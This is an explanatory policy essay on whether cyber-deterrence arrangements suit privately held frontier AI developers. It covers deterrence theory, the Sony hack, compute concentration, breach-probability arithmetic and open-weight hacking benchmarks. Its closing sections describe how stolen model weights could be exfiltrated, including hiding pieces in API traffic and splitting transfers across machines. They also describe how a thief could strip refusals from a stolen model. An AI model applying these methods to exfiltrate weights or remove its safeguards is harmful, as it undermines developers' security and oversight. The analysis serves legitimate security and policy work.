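# Where the cyber precedent breaks down for privately held frontier AI

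## What is the cyber precedent, and why is it applied to AI companies?

Private companies own and run most of the computer networks that hostile states attack. Governments in the United States and most allied countries leave a company such as a bank or power supplier to defend its own systems from day to day, with its own staff and money. The government takes on the work the company cannot do, which is to identify and punish attackers and pass on warnings from its intelligence agencies. This division of labour is the cyber precedent, and many people in AI policy now want to extend it to the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

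### How deterrence works when companies own the targets

To deter someone is to convince them that an action will do them more harm than good. During the Cold War, deterrence usually meant the threat of nuclear retaliation, because nobody could mount an effective defence against nuclear attack. The political scientist Joseph Nye, in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), argued that this model is misleading when applied to cyberattacks. Nuclear deterrence aims at total prevention, whereas millions of cyberattacks happen every year, most of them trivial, so discouraging them is roughly like discouraging crime. Nye described four ways to do it.

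Deterrence by punishment means threatening to retaliate against an attacker. Retaliation can range from diplomatic protest and economic sanctions to physical force and even nuclear weapons, so it need not be a cyberattack. Nye thought punishment would contribute less to deterrence in cyberspace than in nuclear strategy. The defender may not know who attacked, faces many unknown adversaries, and often cannot tell which of their assets it could threaten.

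Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. Patching software and monitoring one's own network are forms of denial. So are backups, because an attacker gains little by destroying what the victim can quickly restore. Denial also works by wasting the attacker's time and tools. Good defences stop most unsophisticated attackers, but the intelligence agencies of a major power will still breach some of them.

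Entanglement deters an attack that would also hurt the attacker. A Chinese attack that shut down the American power grid would damage an economy that China's own growth depends on, while North Korea, which trades little, has much less to lose. Norms deter attacks that would damage the attacker's reputation. Nye doubted that states could ever ban cyber weapons as they banned chemical ones, because the same program can be harmless or malicious depending on who runs it, and no inspector could verify that a country had no stockpile. He saw more hope in a taboo on certain targets, such as civilian infrastructure in peacetime.

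Punishment depends on attribution, which means identifying the attacker with enough confidence to act. Norms also need some attribution, but denial and entanglement need none. Attackers make attribution hard by routing traffic through servers in several countries, hiring proxies and planting false clues. Many people blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase until American prosecutors identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and a US citizen. Nye treated attribution as a matter of degree. A government deciding whether to retaliate can use spies and intercepts as well as forensics, and the attacker never knows how much that government can see. The public is harder to convince, because releasing the evidence may ruin the method used to collect it.

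Classical deterrence combines denial, which means making attacks likely to fail, with punishment. Under private ownership, the company handles denial while the state handles punishment and most of the attribution it requires, and neither can do the other's job well.

The fullest official statement of how the halves should fit together came in 2020 from the US Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body that Congress chartered to find a strategy against serious cyberattacks. Its answer, "layered cyber deterrence", maps closely onto Nye's list:

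- Shape behaviour, through norms, alliances and shared interests (Nye's norms and entanglement).
- Deny benefits, by securing networks together with the companies that own them.
- Impose costs, by keeping the ability and the will to retaliate.

The commission emphasized denial most. It also adopted the Pentagon's idea of "defend forward", under which the government watches and disrupts hostile operations near their source. It gave companies primary responsibility for defending their own networks, and asked the government to support them with the legal authority and intelligence that only it has. Companies that run the most important critical infrastructure (systems such as power, water and finance whose failure would seriously harm the country) would get the government's full support in return for meeting extra security requirements.

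The commission also listed four conditions for any deterrent threat. The other side must understand which behaviour will trigger it. Governments use declaratory policy, their public statements about how they will respond to an attack, partly to make this clear. The threatened penalty must outweigh the gain, and the threat must be credible. The deterrer must also offer some reassurance that it won't carry out the threat if the other side holds back. This last condition gets less attention than the others, but it matters a good deal when the two sides fear each other's technology.

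How well any of this works is disputed. In *Beyond Denial*, a Microsoft-funded Stimson Center report, Siebens and Pytlak (2025) argue that defence and resilience alone have failed to stem the threat, and that governments lack the resolve to draw red lines and enforce them. They note that companies can help trace an attack, but only a government can impose sanctions or retaliate diplomatically. They argue against "persistent engagement", the view that states have tacitly agreed to compete constantly in cyberspace, short of armed conflict, so steadily disrupting the other side makes more sense than threatening it. The government's side of the arrangement has also weakened in the United States, which set it out. CSC 2.0 (2025), the commission's successor project, reported that cuts to cyber diplomacy and science programmes, and the lack of stable leadership at key agencies, had eroded progress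 on the strategy.

### The Sony Pictures attack

In November 2014 hackers broke into the network of Sony Pictures Entertainment. They stole commercial data, employees' personal information and private correspondence, then released malware that left thousands of computers unusable. Sony had to take its whole network offline. A group calling itself the Guardians of Peace claimed responsibility and later threatened the company, its staff and the cinemas that showed its films. The group objected to *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un.

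Sony failed to keep the hackers out, but it called in the FBI within hours. On December 19 the FBI named the North Korean government as the attacker and gave some of its reasons in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation*. The malware shared lines of code, encryption algorithms and deletion methods with earlier North Korean malware. Internet addresses written into the malware had communicated with known North Korean infrastructure. The tools also resembled those used in a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and broadcasters. The FBI withheld the rest of its evidence to protect its sources, and many technical experts were unconvinced. According to Nye, the doubts faded only after a press leak, which exposed a sensitive source, suggested that American intelligence had already been inside North Korean networks.

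Private companies decided whether to release the film. The large American cinema chains refused to show it, and Sony cancelled the release. President Obama, in CNN's *President Obama's End-of-Year Press Conference* (2014), sympathised with Sony but called this a mistake, because a foreign dictator should not be able to impose censorship in the United States. "I wish they had spoken to me first," he said. He promised that the country would respond proportionally, at a time and place of its choosing. Stephan Haggard and Jon Lindsay noted in a 2015 paper for the East-West Center that no US president had blamed a state for a cyberattack before. Sony reversed its decision about a week later, after heavy criticism, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare.

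The division of labour between government and companies has a gap that is often overlooked. When North Korea tried to coerce Sony, the company and its business partners decided whether to give in. The government had a strong interest in the outcome but learned of the decision only after it was made. Sony was reasonably worried about its liabilities, and nobody had given it the job of defending free expression.

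Retaliation came on January 2, 2015, when Obama signed an executive order imposing sanctions. Miller (2015), in *U.S. sanctions North Korea over Sony hack*, reported that the White House called them the "first aspect of our response". They look thin on inspection. According to Reuters' *U.S. slaps more sanctions on North Korea after Sony hack* (2015), they covered ten officials and three organisations: North Korea's military intelligence agency and two companies tied to its weapons programme. Both companies were already under sanctions. American officials conceded that those on the list had no direct part in the hack, although the intelligence agency ran the country's cyber operations. The United States had been sanctioning North Korea since the 1950s, and there was not much left to take away. (North Korea's internet also failed repeatedly over several days from December 22, as the U.S.-China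 Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Position on the Sony Attack* noted. The cause remained a subject of speculation.)

The attempt at censorship failed, though public criticism of Sony probably contributed more to that than the response against North Korea did. The hackers also appear to have continued. In 2018 American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* alleges that the group behind the Sony attack stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and tried to break into the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. It alleges that the group also created WannaCry, the malicious program that in May 2017 locked hundreds of thousands of computers around the world, including many in Britain's National Health Service.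 These are allegations, and nobody can know what North Korea would have done without the sanctions, but there is little sign that punishment changed the group's behaviour.

Punishment seems to have worked better on an attacker with more to lose. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for stealing trade secrets, and in the summer of 2015 it signalled that sanctions might follow. That September President Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support such theft for commercial advantage, which China had previously refused to distinguish from other espionage. Nye credited the threat with changing China's stated policy, "and perhaps its behavior as well". Sceptics answered that the theft never fully stopped.

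### Why AI companies look like the same case

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a developer is a company that trains them. Training produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers let anyone download the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep the weights on servers they control and sell access to the model. A competitor can still copy some of that model's ability without the weights by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation.

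AI developers resemble banks and power companies. Private owners built and run them, and the states most likely to attack them have been attacking American companies for years. The Solarium Commission's list of operations attributed to China includes the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter and a long campaign to steal technology firms' intellectual property. AI developers' model weights and research notes are also valuable intellectual property. A model, like an electricity grid, serves both civilian and military customers, so an attack on it may hurt both.

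A developer also depends on the government for knowledge it cannot gather. Its security team can monitor its own network but cannot see a foreign intelligence service choosing targets or testing tools, and has no lawful way to look. In the Sony case, the evidence that persuaded the doubters apparently came from inside North Korea's networks. If a foreign state broke into a developer's network, the company would need similar help to be sure who had done it, and it would need a government to take any action against that state.

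Some AI developers belong to large technology firms that already have a role in cyber defense. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) describes how such firms do much of the daily work of stopping attacks on themselves and their customers by monitoring networks, fixing flaws and sharing what they find.

The cyber precedent is also politically attractive because it lets a government take an industry's security seriously without running the industry. The Solarium Commission's chairmen wrote that they did not want to burden companies with onerous regulation or force them to hand over their data, and that staying "free and innovative" was the best way to beat the country's adversaries. Anyone who thinks the same about AI will find the model appealing. It also comes with agencies and practices already in place, which is of some use while the United States has no declared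 policy on attacks against AI developers.

These similarities all concern who owns the target and who is likely to attack it. The precedent also depends on what the target contains and what an attacker could do with it, and the comparison is much weaker on those points.

### Five assumptions behind the precedent

The cyber precedent leaves defence to the owners on the assumption that there are many targets and each holds a small part of the whole, so the country will survive if some owners do it badly. Critical infrastructure in the United States spans sixteen sectors and a huge number of separate systems. Lohn says state, local, tribal and territorial governments manage most of it, whereas the Solarium Commission said most of it was in private hands; on either account, the national government does not run it. The assumption was already doubtful in 2017, when Russian operators released the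 NotPetya malware against Ukraine. Separate owners used the same software, and NotPetya exploited flaws in Windows that organisations everywhere had left unpatched. It spread to hospitals, power plants and the shipping company Maersk, with losses that may have reached $10 billion. Chinese hackers also reached many separate companies by breaking into the firms that managed their computers.

*Damage can be repaired.* When malware cut electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, power returned within three to six hours. Lohn reports that many scholars regard the effects of cyberattacks as historically small and reversible. Resilience, which is half of what denial means in practice, makes sense only if there is something to restore. But theft never fitted this pattern, because restoring a backup does nothing about the thief's copy. The stolen F-35 data could not be taken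 back, and neither could the background-check files on 21 million people that hackers took from the US government's personnel office in 2014 and 2015. A foreign intelligence service can go on using those files for decades. Cyber strategists could tolerate such thefts because most stolen files lose value with age, or help the thief only after years of further work.

*The company is a means of hurting the state, and the attacker does not fear the company itself.* A foreign government that plants malware in an American power company wants a way to put pressure on Washington in a crisis. It has no quarrel with the company, and it has less reason to use the malware if relations improve. Sony fits this assumption less well, because North Korea was angry at the studio itself over one of its films. But the regime was objecting to an insult, and it could hardly have believed that Sony was about to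 become more powerful than North Korea.

Stuxnet is a closer forerunner. The malware, which analysts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed more than 1,000 Iranian centrifuges and delayed the country's uranium enrichment. It was a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability it did not yet have. But the centrifuges belonged to a state programme, and the cyber precedent does not cover a private company that a rival fears in the same way. A rival could fear an AI developer like this if the developer might be close to a decisive capability, one that would let its holder override rivals' defences or dominate them. Whether AI can provide such a capability is disputed, but a rival could fear the developer without being certain that it can.

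*The state has the strongest offensive tools.* Lohn counts states among the most capable attackers and says only they can claim to use offensive cyber operations legitimately. If that is right, the country loses little by forbidding companies to strike back, because the government would do it better. But states have never been the only ones with offensive tools. Almost anyone can write a few lines of malicious code or buy them on the dark web. The most expensive tools rely on zero-days, software flaws unknown to those who could fix them, and governments are not the only ones who find those. Some criminal gangs even employ moonlighting state hackers. The state's legal monopoly could also be revised, and the August 2026 memorandum on private cyber operations is relevant to that question.

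*The state's main task is to protect the company.* The FBI treated Sony as a victim and a partner, and praised it for reporting so quickly. The Solarium Commission likewise wrote that the government must "support and enable" the private sector. The commission also wanted to make software makers liable for attacks that exploit flaws they knew about and had not patched, and to require defence contractors to accept searches for intruders on their networks, but those demands still serve the shared aim of keeping attackers out. The dispute over encryption didn't fit this pattern, because police and intelligence agencies wanted lawful access to devices that companies had deliberately made hard to open. The commissioners could agree only on a statement of principles. Offering companies better protection would not have settled the dispute, because the government's objection was to the product itself.

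## What changes when the capability sits in a few companies?

Leaving defence to the owners works best when there are many of them. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, about half of which serve 500 people or fewer, and nearly 3,000 electric utilities. Hackers who shut one down can harm a town or a region, but the rest of the country still has water and power.

The list of frontier developers is much shorter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the leading ones: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX). The newsletter Interconnects counted only four substantial providers of closed models, whose weights stay private. The best Chinese developers are some months behind, and including them would add a handful of names. By any of these counts, there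 are thousands of water systems for every frontier developer.

### Who has the computing power

Developers need enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, to train frontier models and run them for customers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, measures compute in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same capacity.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
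|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These estimates add up to about 6.1 million. The world's working stock was around 16 million at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so the five were using a little under 40% of it. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers and to other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose social media posts and advertisements. Compute was therefore less concentrated than one might expect, but that may change. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have a fifth of the world's compute, and theirs quadruples each year while the world's triples, they would have about 80%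 within five years. Epoch AI offers this as a naive projection, and it would require a huge expansion in chip production.

Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important frontier developers, rent nearly all the compute they use, so they keep their models mostly on other companies' machines.

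About 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Chinese companies owned about 5% at the end of 2025, but that figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by then, about a third of the country's total, though the true number could be less than half or more than twice that. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, estimate that the United States and China together control about 90%.

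### When one weak defender is enough

How much each owner's security matters to everyone else depends on more than the number of owners. The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied a general form of this problem in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). He imagined a low, round island where each citizen owns a wedge of land and builds the sea wall along its edge. A flood comes in over the lowest wall, so everybody gets only as much protection as the least careful citizen provides. Hirshleifer contrasted this with a city ringed by anti-missile batteries that all fire at one incoming missile, where protection depends only on the best shot.

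Hal Varian, another economist, applied the idea to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004). In Varian's model, a system's reliability can depend on everyone's total effort, on the effort of the weakest defender, or on that of the best one. Adding people makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-defender system less reliable. When total effort counts, most people leave the work to whoever has the most to gain from it relative to the cost. In a weakest-defender system, the person with the least to gain sets the level for everyone, because nobody else benefits from making more effort than that person does.

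A power grid is closest to the total-effort case. Each utility that improves its security protects its own customers, and the national gain is roughly the sum of these local gains. The fit is imperfect because utilities are connected. In August 2003, failures that began at one Ohio utility spread and cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. That blackout was an accident, but an attacker might hope to cause a similar one.

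Theft from developers is a weakest-defender problem as long as their models are about equally good, because a foreign intelligence service needs only one frontier model and can target the developer with the poorest security. Developers have commercial reasons to guard their weights whatever their rivals do, so security need not fall as low as Varian's model suggests. But once a developer has done enough to protect its own business, most of the benefit of doing more goes to other people, and only if every other developer does the same.

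A country's position in the race to build better models depends on how good its leading developer is. The fourth-best developer adds little except a chance of taking the lead later. This puts a government in an awkward position, because each extra developer near the frontier gives the country another chance of a breakthrough but also gives thieves another target.

### A worked illustration

The numbers in this illustration are invented, since nobody outside the companies knows the real ones. If a sector has 1,000 owners with equal shares, and each has a 5% chance of a serious breach in any year, then on average 50 owners suffer one and the expected loss is 5% of the sector. In about nineteen years out of twenty, the loss falls between 3.6% and 6.4%, and losing everything is practically impossible.

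Now take four developers with near-equal models, and give each the same 5% yearly chance that a thief copies its weights. The chance that all four keep their weights safe is 0.95 multiplied by itself four times, or about 81.5%. The chance that the thief gets at least one model is therefore

1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 18.5%.

Over five years, the chance rises to about 64%. To keep the yearly chance at 5%, each developer would have to cut its own yearly risk to about 1.3%, about a quarter of the risk each owner faced in the larger sector.

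Having only a few developers lowers the risk in these figures. With one developer, a thief would have a 5% chance of getting a complete frontier model in a given year, but would be almost certain to get one if a thousand developers each had their own. A breach at a developer is worse than a breach at a utility because each developer holds all of what a thief would want.

Having several near-equal developers makes the capability harder to destroy, even though it gives a thief more targets. Suppose an attacker wants to deprive the country of all frontier models and has a 5% chance each year of wrecking any one developer. The chance of wrecking all four in the same year is about one in 160,000.

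All these calculations assume that breaches are independent, but a breach at one company often makes a breach at another more likely. Suppose the 1,000 owners all run the same software, and their 5% risk comes entirely from a single flaw that would let an attacker into all of them. The expected loss is still 5%, but on average the sector loses everything in one year out of twenty and nothing in the other nineteen. NotPetya partly fit this pattern.

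The effect on the developers depends on how the shared risk arises. If their four risks overlapped completely, the chance of at least one theft would drop from 18.5% to 5%, but a successful thief would get all four models. More likely, a shared supplier gives attackers an additional way in. If an attacker has a 3% yearly chance of reaching all four developers through one supplier, the chance of at least one theft rises to about 21%. To bring that down to 5%, each developer must reduce its own risk to about 0.5%, whereas 1.3% was enough without the shared supplier. If the supplier's risk alone is above 5%, the developers cannot meet the target by reducing their own risks alone.

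### The suppliers they share

The developers share many of their suppliers. OpenAI began with Microsoft as its main source of compute and has since added Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Anthropic relies on Amazon and Google, and in 2026 it added CoreWeave and agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, a direct competitor. Meta has large contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. The arrangements Epoch AI describes mean that Google supplies compute to four of the five leading developers, including Google itself.

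A computer needs a copy of a model's weights to run it, so copies exist wherever the model runs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the big cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services. OpenAI does not control the operation of the machines Microsoft uses for this. More companies therefore hold frontier weights than train frontier models. A contract for compute does not show which models run on it, and cloud companies work hard to separate their customers, so a break-in at a shared provider would not necessarily expose every developer's weights. But the security of the weights depends partly on that separation, which a developer can only partly check.

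Chip makers create a similar dependence one level down. Nvidia accounts for more than 60% of the world's AI compute, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Nvidia's chips come with Nvidia's software, which has flaws like any other software. In July 2025 the security firm Wiz described one that could have let a malicious cloud customer take over a shared machine and reach other customers' data and models. Nvidia released a fix, which every affected cloud company then had to install.

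TSMC holds no weights, so a thief inside its network could not steal a model. It matters more as a target for sabotage, because an attack or a war that stopped its factories would hold up all the developers at once. That makes the one-in-160,000 figure much less comforting. The developers could keep running their existing models, but they could get very few new chips.

Contractors and staff are the most scattered part of what a developer has to protect. In November 2025 an attacker broke into Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used on its website for software developers, and took some customers' names and email addresses. The attacker did not reach any models, but a list of people who build software with them is useful for sending those people convincing fake emails. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying files about the company's AI chips and data centres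 while secretly working with two Chinese firms. An employee like that already has inside access and doesn't need to get past the network's outer defences. Developers can limit how many people can reach the weights, but the knowledge of how to train a model is spread across hundreds of researchers who change jobs and talk to each other.

### Fewer places to guard, and more to lose at each

Even with all these suppliers, a government has an easier task than it does with water. It can identify every company that matters and gather their heads of security in one room. It can also afford to spend far more on each company. Spending an extra $1 million to protect every community water system would cost $50 billion, and the same sum divided among five developers would give each of them $10 billion.

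Some companies also have much of their computing power at only one or two sites. By Epoch AI's figures, at the end of 2025 Anthropic was using chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s at Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, over 40% of its estimated total. Two data centres in Memphis held nearly nine-tenths of SpaceXAI's computing power. Guards, inspectors and air defences can be more effective when they have so few sites to cover.

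The drawback of this concentration is that each failure does more damage. If a flood or a missile had hit the Indiana campus, Anthropic would have lost close to half of its compute in a day, whereas no single event could plausibly do the same to the American water supply. Customers are exposed too. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models everywhere in response to one export order, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

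Breaking the industry into smaller companies would not obviously help. Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) see risks either way in *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. If one provider becomes too big to fail, the government may find it harder to protect national security interests against that company's wishes. If there are many providers, the government will struggle to control who gets access to powerful AI, and the companies will struggle to agree on safe practices. The theft arithmetic doesn't bear on the first concern, but it gives some support to the second, since each new firm at the frontier raises the chance that a thief obtains at least one model.

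### How far behind everyone else is

All of this assumes that only a few companies have the capability. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how far that was true of hacking capability. They examined Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot was about to publish.

One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32%. The best open-weight model before it, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had scored 24%. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that the top American models averaged 76.2%.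 The gap was widest at the most dangerous step, getting the target machine to run any code the attacker likes. The most capable models managed that for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 for none.

The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the leading American models got to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times in ten. UK AISI and CAISI point out that the network was easier to attack than a real one, because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. They also tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

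A success rate of one in ten is low, but someone who has the weights can try as many times as they can pay for the computing time. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would give about a 65% chance of at least one success against a network like the simulated one.

In October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an upgraded model that it says rivals the top American models on coding. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before it released the weights. The new model may therefore be further behind on hacking than on other tasks.

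The most recent measurement of the gap in overall ability is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher and writer Sebastian Raschka (2026). For each important open-weight model, Raschka found the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a broad index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship releases had also started out roughly two to six months behind, so there is no sign here that the closed developers are pulling steadily away.

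Other estimates of the general gap are similar. Epoch AI found an average of four months for 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) arrived at 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete. (Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but its figure is slightly less flattering to open models than Epoch AI's.)

The gap between open-weight and closed models has usually been wider in hacking ability. UK AISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as good as closed models from the previous November and February, which put it four to seven months behind. The institute had measured gaps of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, but that was a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared.

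There are two reasons to think all these figures are too low. First, developers can prepare a model for tests whose questions are public, whether they mean to or not. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on private ones. Second, closed developers finish models before they release them. Raschka compared only publicly available models, and notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A rival state worried about a developer's unreleased models would care about that private lead, which outsiders cannot measure.

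Even if the true gap between closed and open models is close to a year, it changes what the weakest-defender model applies to. For any ability that closed models have had for longer than that, the weakest defender is a company that gives its weights away, so the chance that a copy gets out is 100%. Tighter security at the five leading developers can therefore protect only the newest abilities, which are also all that a thief would gain over someone who waited for the next open-weight release. The largest open models need expensive hardware, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer took up to a year to match the frontier.

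Older capabilities can also be useful to attackers. In a study that Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A criminal gang could afford that and would not need to steal anything from a frontier developer.

The value of a few months' lead depends on what advances come in those months. If progress is smooth, the lead is a modest advantage that steadily expires, and defenders can use the time to fix the flaws that the newest models find. But progress in hacking has not been entirely smooth. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had seen since it began testing. After a jump like that, the few companies that made it have an ability the rest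 of the world lacks, and for several months its security depends on how well they guard it.

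## Why is the theft of model weights unlike other cyber theft?

If those companies guard the model badly, a thief can copy it and end their exclusive control, even though they still have all their files. The assumption that damage can be repaired was already weakest for theft, and it is weaker for model weights than for most of what hackers have stolen before.

### A pipeline, a personnel file and a model

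In May 2021 a criminal gang locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution. It paid a ransom of 75 bitcoins, then worth about $4.4 million, and about a month later the Justice Department recovered most of them. Some petrol stations ran out of fuel, but little damage remained by the summer.

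Hackers copied background-check files from the US Office of Personnel Management in the summer of 2014, and the office discovered the theft only in the spring of 2015. The files covered relatives, foreign contacts, debts and psychological treatment, which is what an intelligence service would want to know before approaching someone. The government could pay for credit monitoring and move exposed officers to other posts, but the 5.6 million people whose fingerprints were stolen could not change them.

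| | Colonial Pipeline | Personnel office | A copied frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner loses | Use of the pipeline for five days | The secrecy of the files | Its exclusive hold on the model, which it can still run |
| What the attacker gains | A ransom, most of it only briefly | A guide to who works for the government and how to put pressure on them | The model, free of the owner's controls |
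| When the owner notices | At once | After months | Perhaps never |
| What anyone can undo | Nearly everything | Very little | Nothing |
| How long the harm lasts | Days | Decades | Probably months, longer if the thief builds on the model |

The last row is the most encouraging for developers. A model that led the world in January may be ordinary by December, so a developer can reduce the loss by building a better one, a remedy the personnel office lacked. This does not reverse the loss, because the thief keeps whatever it gained from the copy in the meantime.

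### What a thief can do with a copy

Someone who steals a model's weights saves the great deal of money and time needed to train it. In a detailed study of weight security, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND thought a thief would need only two more things to use a stolen model freely: enough computing power to run it, and its architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that the weights feed into. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

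Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Kimi K2, which Moonshot published in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they fill about a terabyte. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen of them can hold the model with some memory left over for running it. By that measure, the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025 could run very roughly 40,000 copies. Leading closed models may be several times larger, and those chips are already being used for other things, but a state that stole one of these models could probably find the hardware to run a few thousand copies.

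A state that stole model weights would struggle to make money from them. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia lacks the chips and the economies of scale to compete with OpenAI on price, except perhaps with a model that wasn't yet on sale. But an intelligence service doesn't need customers, and could secretly run copies of the model to look for flaws in foreign software.

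The thief also gets no later versions of the model, and may not get the software that lets it browse the web or run programs. The thief's engineers would have to rebuild that software. If the developer had tuned the model for Google's or Amazon's chips, the engineers would also have to adapt it to Nvidia's or to Chinese ones. This is skilled work, but many people outside the leading developers can do it, and they do something similar whenever a new open-weight model comes out.

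How long a stolen model stays useful depends on how quickly other models catch up. Suppose open-weight models are seven months behind in hacking ability, and a thief takes a closed model two months after its release and needs a month to get it running. The thief then has four months before open-weight models match it. If the thief takes the model three months before release instead, the lead lasts nine months. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* treats the theft of unreleased models as the real danger, and this arithmetic supports that view.

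Some of the benefits of stealing a model's weights last even after newer models overtake it. The thief can train away the model's refusals to help with weapons or hacking. It can search for prompts that trick the model and then use them against the developer's customers. It can also have the stolen model write training material for its own next model, without the developer being able to count the requests.

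### Getting a terabyte out

Model weights are much larger than most secrets, which RAND's researchers expected to make copying easier to monitor or prevent. Transferring a terabyte takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but about 93 days if the developer caps the connection at one megabit per second. Raschka found the best open-weight model trailing the frontier by about that long in December 2026, so a thief who began copying a model on its release day would finish at about the time an equally good one became free.

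Models are also growing. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai designed its next flagship, GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, copying the model at one megabit per second would take about nine months.

A cap is harder to apply than this suggests because developers sell access to their models over the internet. If a service sends its customers 100 billion words a day, or about 600 gigabytes of text, a thief could hide pieces of the weights in that stream. The developer therefore has to limit each machine separately and watch for traffic that doesn't look like answers. Even then, an attacker who controls 100 machines can send a different piece from each one and finish in under a day.

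The thief can also shrink the file first. A later version of Kimi K2, for example, stores most of its parameters in half a byte each and takes up about 600 gigabytes. A cap on network transfers doesn't stop an insider who can plug a storage device into the machine, since a terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

### How well developers guard their weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 study, including eight senior security staff at frontier developers and six government specialists. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study, reports 38 distinct ways to attack the weights. RAND generally included a method only if someone had already used it against a real digital system, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. For a few newer methods, it accepted a majority view that they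 were likely to work.

The study then set out five security levels, based on the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders. Level 4 is meant to stop the routine operations of leading intelligence services, and level 5 their highest-priority operations.

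A bank can operate without the highest levels of security. Under the cyber precedent, companies and governments accept that a major power's intelligence service will get into some private networks, and the bank is expected to recover and the state to respond. An AI developer suffers the full loss as soon as an attacker copies its model weights, so it needs to stop the attackers that other companies leave to the government.

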